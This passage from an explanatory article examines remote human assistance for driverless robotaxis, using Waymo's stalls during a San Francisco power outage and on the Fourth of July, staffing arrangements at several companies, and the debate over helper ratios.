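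Markey's report treats the foreign licences and longer delays as serious risks and raises the possibility that either might explain the school bus error. The NTSB places the helper in Michigan, so the overseas operation can't have caused that mistake. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules and leaves collisions and other complex incidents to a team in the United States. A foreign driving test still might not cover American school-bus rules, so training for each type of request probably matters more than the licence.

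The replies also show that the companies organise the work differently. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work just under seven hours, not counting breaks, and get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains new helpers for about 60 days. Waymo retrains its helpers every six months and had an outside body, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme in 2025. None of the replies gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell which arrangements work best.

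Motional's reply does include some evidence of progress. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. Motional attributes the drop to better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. But it didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show how much less often the cars need help.

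Even in his letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) wrote that remote helpers are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Videos posted online showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025).

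Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent helpers a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, the requests came faster than helpers could answer them, and cars waited in already congested streets.

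Such a backlog can build quickly. Suppose 20 helpers each spend 30 seconds on a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 35 requests a minute, but if 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. The next car to send a request then waits seven and a half minutes.

If cars run into trouble independently, a company can staff for the average number of requests, because quiet and busy moments even out. But the power cut caused the same uncertainty in hundreds of cars on the same afternoon. Smith points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith had suggested that the cause might have been poor management of the queue, a loss of wireless coverage, or cars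 rejecting every suggestion.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some accounts describe these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times. The figure of 7,000 crossings also does not show how well the cars coped, since it may include cars that first blocked the junction for several minutes.

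According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders. Waymo eventually suspended service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

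The company then began to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo hasn't published the details, but a calculation with invented figures shows why this could work. A signal with no visible light may really be dark, or the cameras may have missed a lit one. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the cameras miss one lit signal in 1,000. The chance that a signal that looks dark really is dark is then:

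0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

If the car calculates a 9% chance that the signal has lost power, it makes sense to ask a helper for confirmation, because the light may well be red. In a district where half the signals have lost power, the same calculation gives 99.9%, and the car can go ahead under four-way-stop rules without a helper.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had increased training for hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. It also would not give the ratio of helpers to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published worldwide totals for both.

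The outage update seems a good fix for the next power cut, as long as the car can still receive it. An earthquake could bring down the phone network as well as the traffic lights, and leave debris on the roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. He also wants companies to plan for enough helpers during a surge. Zoox says it monitors how busy its helpers are, and can bring in more or make fewer robotaxis available.

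### The Fourth of July, and staying away

The next mass failure in San Francisco, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. Dozens of Waymos stalled in traffic after more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on the waterfront. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. Several cars ran out of charge in the gridlock and had to wait for tow trucks, and better handling of dark traffic lights would not have helped them. KQED reports that more than 30 others became stuck in the only parking area for the show.

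A fireworks show is scheduled months ahead, so Waymo could have kept most of its cars away. Keeping cars away is the most reliable option for a foreseeable event, because it doesn't depend on the car detecting that it can't interpret the scene or on a helper being available. Waymo used the same approach when it withdrew from freeways in November 2026. City officials can also mark an emergency scene on a digital map and expect robotaxis to stay outside it. At the March hearing, San Francisco officials said Waymo had to comply with such closures.

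Keeping cars away from a place deprives people of the service, perhaps when they most need a ride home. It also works only for places that somebody can identify beforehand. Bus shelters are easy to identify because they rarely move, so engineers could mark each one on the map as off-limits to the planner, whether or not the sensors detect anyone inside. That would make the planner's choices worse only in the very rare emergency where an empty shelter was the safest way out.

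### A safety net or a hidden driver?

Supporters of remote assistance consider it a normal part of running a driverless service. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, argues for talking openly about the partnership between people and automated vehicles. Judging by the small number of helpers, the cars also seem to need them rarely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The newsletter Understanding AI, quoted by Human Progress, calls that number "surprisingly small".

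The ratio rules out a person secretly driving each car, but it doesn't show that requests are rare. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides at the time. If helpers were busy half the time and each request took 15 seconds, they could handle three or four requests per ride. The same staffing would also fit a company whose cars seldom need help but which keeps people ready for a surge.

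In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman says Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't operate the controls. His point is strongest when the car follows a helper's answer that it can't check, as it did with the school bus, because the helper then makes the decision that matters even though the software steers. Koopman doesn't object to remote assistance if companies do it safely, and he thinks robotaxis could not currently provide a general service without it.

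Waymo's low injury rates come from cars that already had remote helpers available, so they support using the software and helpers together in ordinary conditions. They don't show how safe the software would be alone. They also don't show what happens when too few helpers are available, because a Waymo that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes may never appear in a crash report.

Waymo told Markey that the number of requests doesn't matter for judging its software, because the cars resolve most of them without help. It also considers the figure a trade secret. The company is right that the number would be easy to misread. A cautious car might send many unnecessary requests, while one that drove past the crowded shelter without detecting anyone would send none. It would be more useful to know how often helpers give a wrong answer that the car acts on, and how long cars wait for an answer when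 the whole fleet needs help at once.
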